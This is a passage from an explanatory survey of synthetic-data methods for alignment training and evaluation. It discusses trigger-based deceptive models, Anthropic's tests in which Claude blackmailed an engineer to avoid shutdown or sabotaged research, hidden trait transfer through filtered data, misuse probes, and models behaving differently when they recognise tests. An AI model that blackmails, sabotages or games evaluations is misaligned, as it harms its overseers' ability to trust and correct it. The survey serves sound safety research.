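The post's main test case is a model that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but finding the factors is so hard that no synthesizer can put them in a training input. If someone eventually publishes them, they may appear in a real input, and the model will then misbehave for the first time. Synthetic honeypots, which are scenarios developers invent to tempt a model to misbehave, would not expose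 this model unless they contained the factors. The same problem arises with any signal that is easier to check than to produce, such as a valid digital signature. Christiano's censor could hide the signal, but only if the distinguisher recognized it.

The best reply is that the overseer doesn't need the factors. The adversary only has to write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A model can respond only to signals it can detect, so it must contain a procedure that checks for the factors. The overseer would be a person assisted by copies of the model and by tools for inspecting its internals. Such an overseer should know about every signal the model can detect, and could find the check and work out what the model does when the check succeeds.

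This reply depends on inspection tools that work even when a model is trying to deceive them, and on the overseer accurately estimating probabilities for inputs nobody has seen. Looking for existing signals may also not be enough, since a model that behaves well now might become deceptive after thinking more or learning more about its situation.

Descriptions also help little against a model that misbehaves at random, like the one Kokotajlo imagined, because its failures have no signal in common. If such a model behaved acceptably in all m decisions it made in training, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions in use is n / (m + n + 1). This is about 50% if the model makes as many decisions in use as in training, and about 1% if it makes a hundredth as many, though most deployed systems make far more.

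The overseer also relies on copies of the model it is checking, and if the model is deceptive, its copies may hide the problem. The post suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust, and searching back through the training history for the point where the unacceptable behaviour began. They could then retrain from just before that point, provided the trusted version can recognize the behaviour before the newer model becomes able to deceive it. The post offers no experimental test of this procedure, and in 2022 Redwood Research still listed as an open question whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

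## Choosing the scenarios and the answers

Developers who know which failures to target still have to choose training scenarios and decide what a good answer looks like. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) varied both while trying to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving as agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. Improving the answers helped more than matching the scenarios closely to the tests.

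### A gap in the safety data

In 2025, Anthropic placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could act through tools such as email. In one test, a model that learned it would be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to a shorter version of Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*. The original case study, *Agentic misalignment*, reports no sign of such behaviour in real deployments.

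Almost all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Such data had worked well enough for models that people used mainly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the failures:

- The safety training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalized badly.
- The safety training had left gaps, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a vast collection of text that includes science fiction about dangerous AI.

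They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. When they ran a reduced version of the later training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour rate fell slightly and soon levelled off, whereas training that encouraged misbehaviour should have raised it. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of one character, and applied it less when playing another.

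The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. The reduced training run concentrated on safety data, and a later experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, used only environments about avoiding harm. Neither could show what training for capabilities had contributed. Also, even when new data fix a problem, missing data may not have caused it.

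### Different answers to the same scenarios

The team first tried training on situations that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of honeypots that each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. The team trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. These contained about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). The misbehaviour rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

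They then changed the answers. While generating responses, they gave Claude extra instructions to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

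Both sets of transcripts show acceptable behaviour, but the explanations differ. In an example without the extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats reads emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses the rival's safety record and briefly rejects sabotage. In an example with those instructions, the assistant could alter performance data. It calls this falsification, acknowledges that the metric is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels.

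Selection may explain part of the difference. The researchers discarded every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved, which probably removed many of the most tempting scenarios. More of those scenarios would have stayed in the training data when extra instructions made Claude behave better. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, but that check controlled for the number of scenarios, not their difficulty.

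### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the team's best dataset, "difficult advice", a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and asked the assistant what to do. The assistant only gave advice, and the dataset contained no honeypots. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much network capacity automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

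The pipeline has six steps:

1. The developers divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and improves it.
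5. Claude writes a response under a system prompt, a set of background instructions, that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it better.

This 3-million-token dataset matched the result of 85 million tokens of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving out steps.

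| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots with acceptable answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots with answers that discuss ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not given | 2% |
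| Difficult advice without step 6 | not given | 19% |

Step 4 was meant to make the prompts more realistic. Claude was instructed to write less tidy user messages, avoid users who introduce themselves by name, and not mention abilities the assistant plainly lacked. Skipping this step made no measurable difference to the misbehaviour rate, but most of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite.

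Sonnet 4 wrote the data it was trained on, because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour. The improvement therefore didn't come from imitating a stronger model. But the rewrite could change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so its effect is less direct evidence for the value of reasons than the honeypot comparison is.

### What resemblance to a test can fix

With ordinary answers, training on the honeypots worked slightly better than training on the advice (15% compared with 19%). With better answers, both reached about 1%, the advice with 1/28 as much data. Matching the test's scenarios therefore helped much less than improving the answers. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the datasets differed in size and the researchers used different methods to improve the answers.

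Any competent distinguisher could tell a chat about a power grid from a test in which an agent reads emails about its own shutdown, but both involve deciding whether to break rules or evade oversight to reach a goal. The pipeline's designers arranged this by giving Claude a summary of the misbehaviour that worried them and asking it for relevant principles. The advice set therefore still targeted a known failure, although it differed from the tests in format and in who faced the dilemma.

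The model trained on advice also behaved better outside the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, it scored best overall, ahead of the models trained on the small and large honeypot sets. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

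A test covers only a few of the situations in which a model might fail. Training on close copies of those test scenarios can improve the test result while leaving the wider problem in place, and it also makes the test worse at detecting that problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider this approach sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that even after the broader training, several later Claude models interfered with a simulated research project without permission, though they told the team what they had done.

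### Tools that nobody needs

Developers can also vary the format of their data without changing the requests. Kutasov and colleagues started from reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, usually with no system prompt. They kept the user's message the same and added tool definitions and a variety of longer system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human was always present.

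Mixing these environments with the simple ones made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the honeypot tests. The researchers describe the two additions together, so the contribution of each is unclear.

Tools had probably become a misleading cue, because the safety data almost never included them. Adding unused tools to that data breaks the association, as random colours and textures did for Tobin and colleagues. It also takes little work, because a request that should be refused without tools should usually still be refused when one is available.

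### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expected of AI systems in general. They took pretrained models and trained them first on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, then on a small set of ordinary chats. Training on a large set of documents that emphasized stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In an appendix, they report that a varied set of over 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%.

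These figures aren't comparable with the drop from 22% to 1%. The 65% is for blackmail alone, in models that had received only light training after pretraining, while the 22% is an average over three tests for a finished model. The documents prevented about 70% of the failures and the difficult advice about 95%, but from different starting points.

To keep the documents varied, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divided each into subtypes. A generator can leave out some kinds of input when it chooses freely, and asking for each type explicitly is a simple way to guard against this. The process produced several thousand descriptions, and Claude wrote several documents for each. Another copy of Claude revised the drafts, and a final step scored them for consistency with the constitution. The instructions banned names that the model overused,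 including Chen and Sarah.

Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar temptations. They included the characters' thoughts so that the model could learn reasons as well as actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many emphasized psychological skills such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism, but the researchers don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

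The benefits lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents, and then applied reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it. The researchers caution that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its environments rewarded cheating.

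### Small-scale tests of giving reasons

Outside researchers have tested the value of reasons in simpler settings. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to the new questions. When each training response also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", it boxed 94.5%.

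The rate was still 97.4% when training ignored the boxed part of each response, so the model had not simply learned to produce boxes by repetition. But a neutral sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy could not explain why. Other filler sentences gave rates from 21.5% upwards. Extra text can therefore change how a behaviour generalizes even when it gives no reason for the behaviour, so an improvement from training on ethical reasoning may not all come from the reasoning. A sentence that states a rule is also much simpler than an argument for following it.

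The pattern was similar for animal welfare. A model trained on advice that explained why animal suffering mattered showed more concern for animals in new situations than one trained on similar advice that gave only ordinary practical reasons.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated difficult advice and stories from Claude's constitution. As a control, they used almost the same pipeline with a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical values. Small open models trained on the constitutional data resisted jailbreaks better and almost stopped leaking information in simulated agent tasks, while the handbook data made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The benefit therefore came from the values in the data, not merely from Claude's writing style or the format. However, the strongest version of the method also made models refuse more harmless requests.

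### Errors in inputs and errors in answers

A simple formula separates the two ways synthesized data can be wrong. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) studied how to preserve a model's safety training during further training for another purpose, such as solving maths problems. Mixing in the original safety data would help, but developers rarely publish it. GR-SAP therefore has the model generate its own safety requests and answers as a substitute.

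Let D(x) be the probability of request x in the original data and μ(y | x) the probability of answer y to it. Let D̂(x) and P(y | x) be the same probabilities in the synthesized data. The difference between the two datasets is

KL(original ‖ synthesized) = KL(D ‖ D̂) + E[KL(μ(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and E is an average over requests from the original data. The formula holds because the joint probability of a request and answer is the probability of the request times the probability of the answer given the request. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence splits into an error in the inputs and an error in the answers.

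Matching the inputs can't remove the second term, just as it can't remove λ from Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Suppose the synthesized requests match the originals perfectly, the correct answer is always a particular refusal, and the model gives that refusal only 80% of the time. Then the first term is zero and the second is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

Fang and colleagues argue that both terms are small in practice, but their evidence is limited. They could check the safety data of only one model, for which the synthesized requests scored 0.455 against the original ones on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Public safety datasets averaged 0.293, so the synthesized requests were closer but still far from a perfect match.

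The choice of answers made a large difference for one model, Llama 3. The table shows its average rate of harmful answers after further training on five ordinary tasks. Where the researchers added safety data, it made up 10% of the mix.

| Safety data added | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| Public dataset (Beavertails) | 31.60% |
| Synthesized, unprocessed | 5.91% |
| Synthesized and filtered, with unsafe answers removed | 4.99% |
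| Synthesized and filtered, with unsafe answers revised | 0.58% |

Removing an unsafe answer also removes the request that produced it, so the training data lose the cases where the model most needs correction. Revision keeps those requests and gives them good answers. Fang and colleagues also sampled difficult and easy requests equally where they had enough difficult ones, so the improvement reflects a change in the inputs as well as the answers. For OLMo 2, which already gave few harmful answers, revision made little difference compared with removal (0.50% versus 0.55%).

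The formula measures how well one dataset substitutes for another, but it can't predict everything a model will learn from the substitute. The difficult advice data had a very large input error relative to the tests of Claude as an agent, since a chat about a user's dilemma almost never looks like an agent's task. Training on it worked anyway because the model generalized from the chats to the agent tasks.

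### Traits that survive filtering

Even answers that look harmless can carry traits from the model that wrote them. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, calls this "phantom transfer". Draganov and colleagues had already shown that a model prompted to have an attitude could pass it on through training data to a model from another family, even after filters removed text related to the attitude.

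Dixit tested agents, using about 1,000 sequences of tool calls generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some sequences included harmful steps, such as lowering another program's priority to free up computing power. Gemini made a second set by removing the harmful steps, and a third by generating harmless sequences from the start. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set and measured how often the resulting model leaked confidential information in one of Anthropic's simulated dilemmas.

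| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public examples of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed, written by Gemini | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included, written by Gemini | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps had almost no effect. Something in the remaining steps, perhaps the choice or order of tools, still made the model more likely to leak, but Dixit's experiment doesn't show what it was. Even the harmless sequences raised the rate, so some of the damage comes from this type of training itself. The sequences contained no written reasoning, and Dixit used one student model and a single prompt for each scenario. The same models showed no scheming in another set of tests.

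More data can make the problem worse. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a teacher model with a system prompt telling it to be evil. The student was trained only on data unrelated to that prompt, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7% as the amount of data grew. Developers who find a bad trait in a teacher model may therefore have to change the model or its prompt and regenerate the data.

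The same mechanism can be useful. Kutasov and colleagues removed their extra instructions from the transcripts, but the instructions still affected the trained model because they had shaped the answers. However, a reader can see the ethical reasoning in those transcripts, whereas Dixit found no sign of malicious intent in the tool names.

### Teachers close to the student

A stronger model doesn't always write better training answers. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught new tasks to small Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Another model rewrote each example answer in its own words, and they kept only rewrites with the correct final answer. They compared rewriters from the same family as the small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, against stronger and less closely related models with 27 and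 31 billion.

On average, students taught by related models scored higher than students taught by stronger models, with 65.5% against 63.0% on chemistry questions and 57.9% against 53.3% on tool use. This held in tool use even though the related models' rewrites were correct only 82.9% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the stronger models. There were exceptions. In chemistry, for example, one of the stronger models was a better teacher than the related model with 14 billion parameters.

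Koh and colleagues chose rewriters by how much probability the student model assigned to their answers. Training on answers in an unfamiliar style changes the student more, which can damage its other abilities. When they trained one model on 23 different maths datasets, the size of the change in its outputs correlated strongly with how much it forgot in other subjects (absolute rank correlation of 0.85).

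When the goal is to change a model's character, a teacher similar to the student has the disadvantage of producing weaker traits. In the experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, de la Fuente and Conmy found that explanations written by GPT-4.1 produced stronger traits than the student's own, but reduced the student's accuracy on difficult science questions. Explanations from a larger model in the student's family preserved accuracy about as well as the student's own, while those from a more capable but unrelated model did not.

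An experiment on a larger model used data from another project, Model Spec Midtraining. Mixing the new answers with the student's own responses to unrelated requests avoided most of the loss of accuracy and kept the desired behaviour, provided the mixing began at the start. Adding the student's responses afterwards restored accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

A teacher model closely related to the student may also pass on hidden traits more easily. Dixit cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher passed traits to a student through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, when the two shared a base model. A developer who picks a closely related teacher to protect the student's abilities therefore has more reason to check the teacher's behaviour first.

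### Which dimensions to broaden

The advice, stories and unused tools all widened the training data beyond what the tests required. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a January 2026 post by Seth Herd, makes a general case for doing this. Herd argues that classifying inputs only as inside or outside the training distribution is too crude, because it matters how far outside they are and in which direction.

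Herd's example is a network trained to recognize forks. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar cases. A fork with six tines is familiar in most respects but outside the training range in an important one, the number of tines. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several ways at once. Herd compares this last case to training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour will extend to running the world.

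He proposes broadening the data to include more kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user who argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. He also proposes varying details that should not affect the decision, such as context and length. He expects a small proportion of such examples to help with little downside, but warns that they could backfire if they conflict with the rest of the training. A system trained to seek power, and then to describe itself as a helpful assistant, might learn to treat the description as false.

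In the comments, one reader asked how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions. A photograph has an angle and a light source, but a sequence of words has no obvious equivalent. The reader also worried that, with so many dimensions, broadening the data even slightly would spread the examples too thinly. Herd replied that he didn't know which dimensions mattered, "and I don't think anyone else does either". He added that training for honesty might teach a model to be honest only when someone can check.

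Thin coverage may be enough if the model can learn to ignore each irrelevant detail separately. Suppose ten details should make no difference to a decision, and each has five possible versions. There are almost 9.8 million combinations, so 10,000 examples can cover only about 0.1% of them. But if the versions are equally common and independent, each appears about 2,000 times, and each pair of versions from two different details appears about 400 times. If the model fails only on one particular combination of all ten details, however, the examples will almost certainly not include it.

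Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had apparently tried something similar with Sonnet 4.5 and had increased the model's evaluation awareness. Herd agreed that this was bad news and suggested that more varied contexts might help. A third commenter asked why developers with a process for generating good decisions wouldn't use it directly. Herd answered that training is more efficient, and that a capable model might ignore instructions in a prompt more easily than values learned in training.

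Researchers have since begun to measure how training on one value affects others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then placed each trained model in situations where two values conflicted and measured how its support for every value had changed.

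Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best predictions came from the model's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.45. One method measured how that activity differed between responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it, then compared these differences for each pair of values. Any measure that treats both directions of transfer alike could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because training on value A can affect value B more than the reverse.

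Developers could make these comparisons before training to choose which values need their own examples. The predictions are still rough, and they apply to values, not to formats such as tool use, where Claude 4's safety data had a gap.

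## Testing whether the improvement reaches new situations

Training on synthesized data usually improves results on more data from the same generator, but developers need to know whether it also improves behaviour on deployment inputs, including kinds that nobody thought to generate.

### What a random split measures

Developers who train on a random 80% of their synthesized examples and test on the rest face the same limit as in the usual workflow, because both sets come from the same generator. If the generator never writes multi-agent inputs, the test result will be the same whether the model fails on all such inputs or none.

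Near-duplicates make the test even easier. Suppose the generator starts from 500 outlines and writes 20 examples from each, and a random 20% of the examples are held out for the test. The chance that a given test example has none of its 19 siblings in the training set is 0.2^19, or about one in 19 trillion. The model has almost certainly trained on a variation of every test example. Splitting by outline instead of by example keeps those siblings out of the training set, but all the outlines still come from one generator.

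*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, then tested the models on two sets of questions. The researchers had generated several documents for each scenario in the first set and none for the second, so they could check whether the models had learned more than the questions used to generate the documents.

### Holding out whole kinds of input

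A held-out distribution is a whole kind of input that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. They can set one up as follows:

1. List the ways deployment inputs may differ from the synthesized ones, such as length, format, subject, language and available tools.
2. Assign some kinds to training, some to validation (for choosing between models and settings) and some to the final test.
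3. Remove any test input that shares an outline or a request with a training input.
4. Include both inputs that the system should act on and similar ones that it should leave alone.
5. Make all the choices, run the final test once, and report each kind separately.

If developers see a weak result on a held-out kind of input and generate training data to fix it, that kind is no longer held out, and they need a different one for the next test.

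The number of held-out kinds of input matters as well as the number of examples. A thousand long documents can measure the error rate on long documents precisely, but they are only one new kind. Even if five held-out kinds were a random sample of the kinds in deployment, a model that handled all five well could still, at 95% confidence, fail on up to 45% of kinds, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05.

### A misuse detector for Gemini

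*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 study by Google DeepMind, used kinds of input held out of training to test detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the detectors are probes, which score each request using Gemini's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The system can block a request whose score exceeds a threshold.

The team trained its main probes on just 3,175 examples, and divided the kinds of input like this:

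| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary requests | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
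| Attacks with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | no | no | yes |

Even the familiar kinds of input changed between stages. The ordinary traffic in training came from one Google product, while the ordinary traffic in validation and testing came from another. This traffic consisted only of non-coding requests in the validation set and only of coding requests in the test set.

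The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long ordinary requests averaged over 900,000. To make the long inputs, the team surrounded short requests with large amounts of openly licensed code. It started with 2,147 long attacks, but 1,711 contained a request that matched the short training data. The team removed these, leaving 436 for the test, because a probe could otherwise have scored well by recognizing requests from its training data.

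The table gives error rates for five probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that asks it to classify the request.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
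| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.52% |
| Highest-scoring window (selected design) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The attention probe averages over all the tokens using learned weights. It caught about 90% of short attacks but only 12% of long ones. Testing on a random split of the short data would not have revealed this drop.

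A probe that averages its scores across all tokens can miss an attack in a long input. In a simplified example, a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +10, and every other token scores −1. With 900 other tokens, the average is +0.1, so a threshold of zero catches the attack. With 900,000, the average is about −1, and the probe misses it. The selected design instead computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which is +10 in this example at either length.

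Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. The activations for million-token inputs didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to build a system to load them in pieces. The selected design performed similarly on long inputs without being trained on any.

A probe that relies only on high-scoring tokens can flag too many ordinary requests. One such probe caught every long attack, so it would have ranked first on a test with only attacks, but it also flagged 82% of long ordinary requests.

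A single average would also have hidden much of the attention probe's weakness on long attacks. The attention probe misses 88% of them and the selected design misses 3%, but their scores on the team's overall error measure differ only modestly, at 3.53% and 2.64%. That measure penalizes false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

The new architecture solved the length problem, but the selected probe still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the rewritten ones. The table only partly supports the team's conclusion that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data also reduced its misses on multi-turn and rewritten attacks, but only by seven or eight percentage points. The training data already included 41 multi-turn attacks, and the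 comparison doesn't show how much they contributed.

The 3.03% figure may be slightly optimistic, because the team developed its designs to fix the failure on long inputs and selected this one after comparing test results. Another design, which missed 4.76% of long attacks, came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Those scores included errors on long inputs, so long inputs were no longer fully held out for that design.

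### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike a classifier of this kind, a language model that acts as an agent may recognize a test and behave differently. This evaluation awareness can make results misleading even on a held-out kind of input. Synthesized scenarios often look invented, with conveniently placed evidence or implausible tool results. A model trained on good answers to them could learn to behave well in general, or only when an input looks invented. Testing on new scenarios from the same generator can't distinguish these outcomes.

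Let a be the share of test inputs that the model recognizes as tests, f_test its failure rate on those inputs, and f_real its failure rate on the rest. The measured failure rate is

a · f_test + (1 − a) · f_real

Suppose that before training, the model recognizes 20% of the test inputs as tests and has a 20% failure rate on both recognized and unrecognized inputs. Training raises the recognized share to 90% and lowers f_test to 1%, but leaves f_real at 20%. The measured failure rate drops from 20% to 2.9%, although the model behaves no better on inputs it does not recognize as tests.

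*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that can make a model aware it is being tested, a suspicious task and an unrealistic environment. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while acting as assistants inside an AI company. Another language model played the users and wrote the tool results, using software that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

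To test the environment separately, they collected real Claude Code sessions from the institute's own staff, had a language model summarize the tasks, and ran those tasks in the simulation. When models compared a real session with a simulated one, most did worse than chance at identifying the simulation. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions. Since the environment was fairly convincing, they probably recognized the scenarios mainly by their tasks, which more realistic tool results can't fix.

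Souly and colleagues confirmed no cases of sabotage. They also counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test:

| Model | Mentions with reasoning | Mentions without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 17.1% | 12.7% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included honeypots. But when the researchers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points better at telling sabotage tests from real use in some settings. The lower rate of mentions therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was less able to adapt its behaviour to a test.

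The simulator can also lower the count. If a model mentions a test, the simulator may go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, so the final version contains fewer mentions than the model made. Souly and colleagues therefore measured the final version, all versions together, and the average across versions separately.

### Awareness in released models

Opus 4.5 was trained on data such as requests for advice instead of honeypots. Its mentions of testing fell in an early snapshot but rose again during training and ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model.

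Anthropic could not fully explain the rise. It suspects the cause was training that taught the model to think more carefully about the motives behind a user's request, since one possible motive is to test the model. If so, removing inputs that look like tests isn't enough, because training on thoughtful answers to ordinary requests can also teach a model to look for tests.

To find out whether Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, Anthropic identified patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with being tested, and suppressed them as the model ran. This modestly increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits. Suppressing randomly chosen patterns had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase probably came from disrupting the model's activity in general. In separate tests of the model as an agent, suppressing the test-related patterns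 did not change the rates of research sabotage or framing someone for a crime, but slightly increased blackmail. Anthropic judged that awareness affected behaviour less than in Sonnet 4.5, though it had used somewhat different methods for the two models.

Mentions have since increased further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports them in about 6% of transcripts in its automated audit, substantially more than for other recent models and mostly in the most extreme scenarios. This figure isn't comparable with the institute's 17.1%, which came from different scenarios. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching closely.

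The Sonnet 5 results also show which kinds of test are most realistic. Anthropic compared three kinds of audit with real coding sessions, using probes of the model's activity and the model's own ratings of how artificial each transcript seemed. Both methods easily distinguished fully invented scenarios with simulated tools from real sessions. The probes could not distinguish scenarios based on real sessions from the sessions themselves, though the model's ratings could to some extent. The ratings showed no difference between real sessions and invented scenarios with real tools. Starting from real transcripts therefore seems to make audits more realistic, but the two methods differ on how much.

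Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also miss most of its awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. The model mentioned this awareness in 1.1% of individual turns, and in another 6.5% only its internal activity showed it.

GPT-6 Astra also voiced awareness more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulations, so the trend is not limited to Claude. In a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

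### Whether the effect survives further training

Developers often train a model further after teaching it good behaviour, so a useful test also checks how the model behaves after that later training. This is especially important for midtraining, which comes between pretraining and the final stages. Developers often use midtraining to teach a model from documents instead of example conversations.

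In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a text that describes how a model should behave and why, and then on example conversations. In a small demonstration, they trained two copies of a model on documents about different specifications. The first specification attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted either explanation, and the documents determined which one each copy applied to other topics.

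They also tested a specification about self-preservation on scenarios where an agent learns its company may replace it. The table gives the rate of harmful actions.

| Model | Before | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The training conversations had a single user message and no tools, while the tests involved long tasks with tools, so the improvement reached a new format. The subject was less new because the specification discussed self-preservation directly. The advantage from the documents depended on the amount of later training. With many more example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero even without the documents.

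OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much less transfer. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, and another copy on a similar amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

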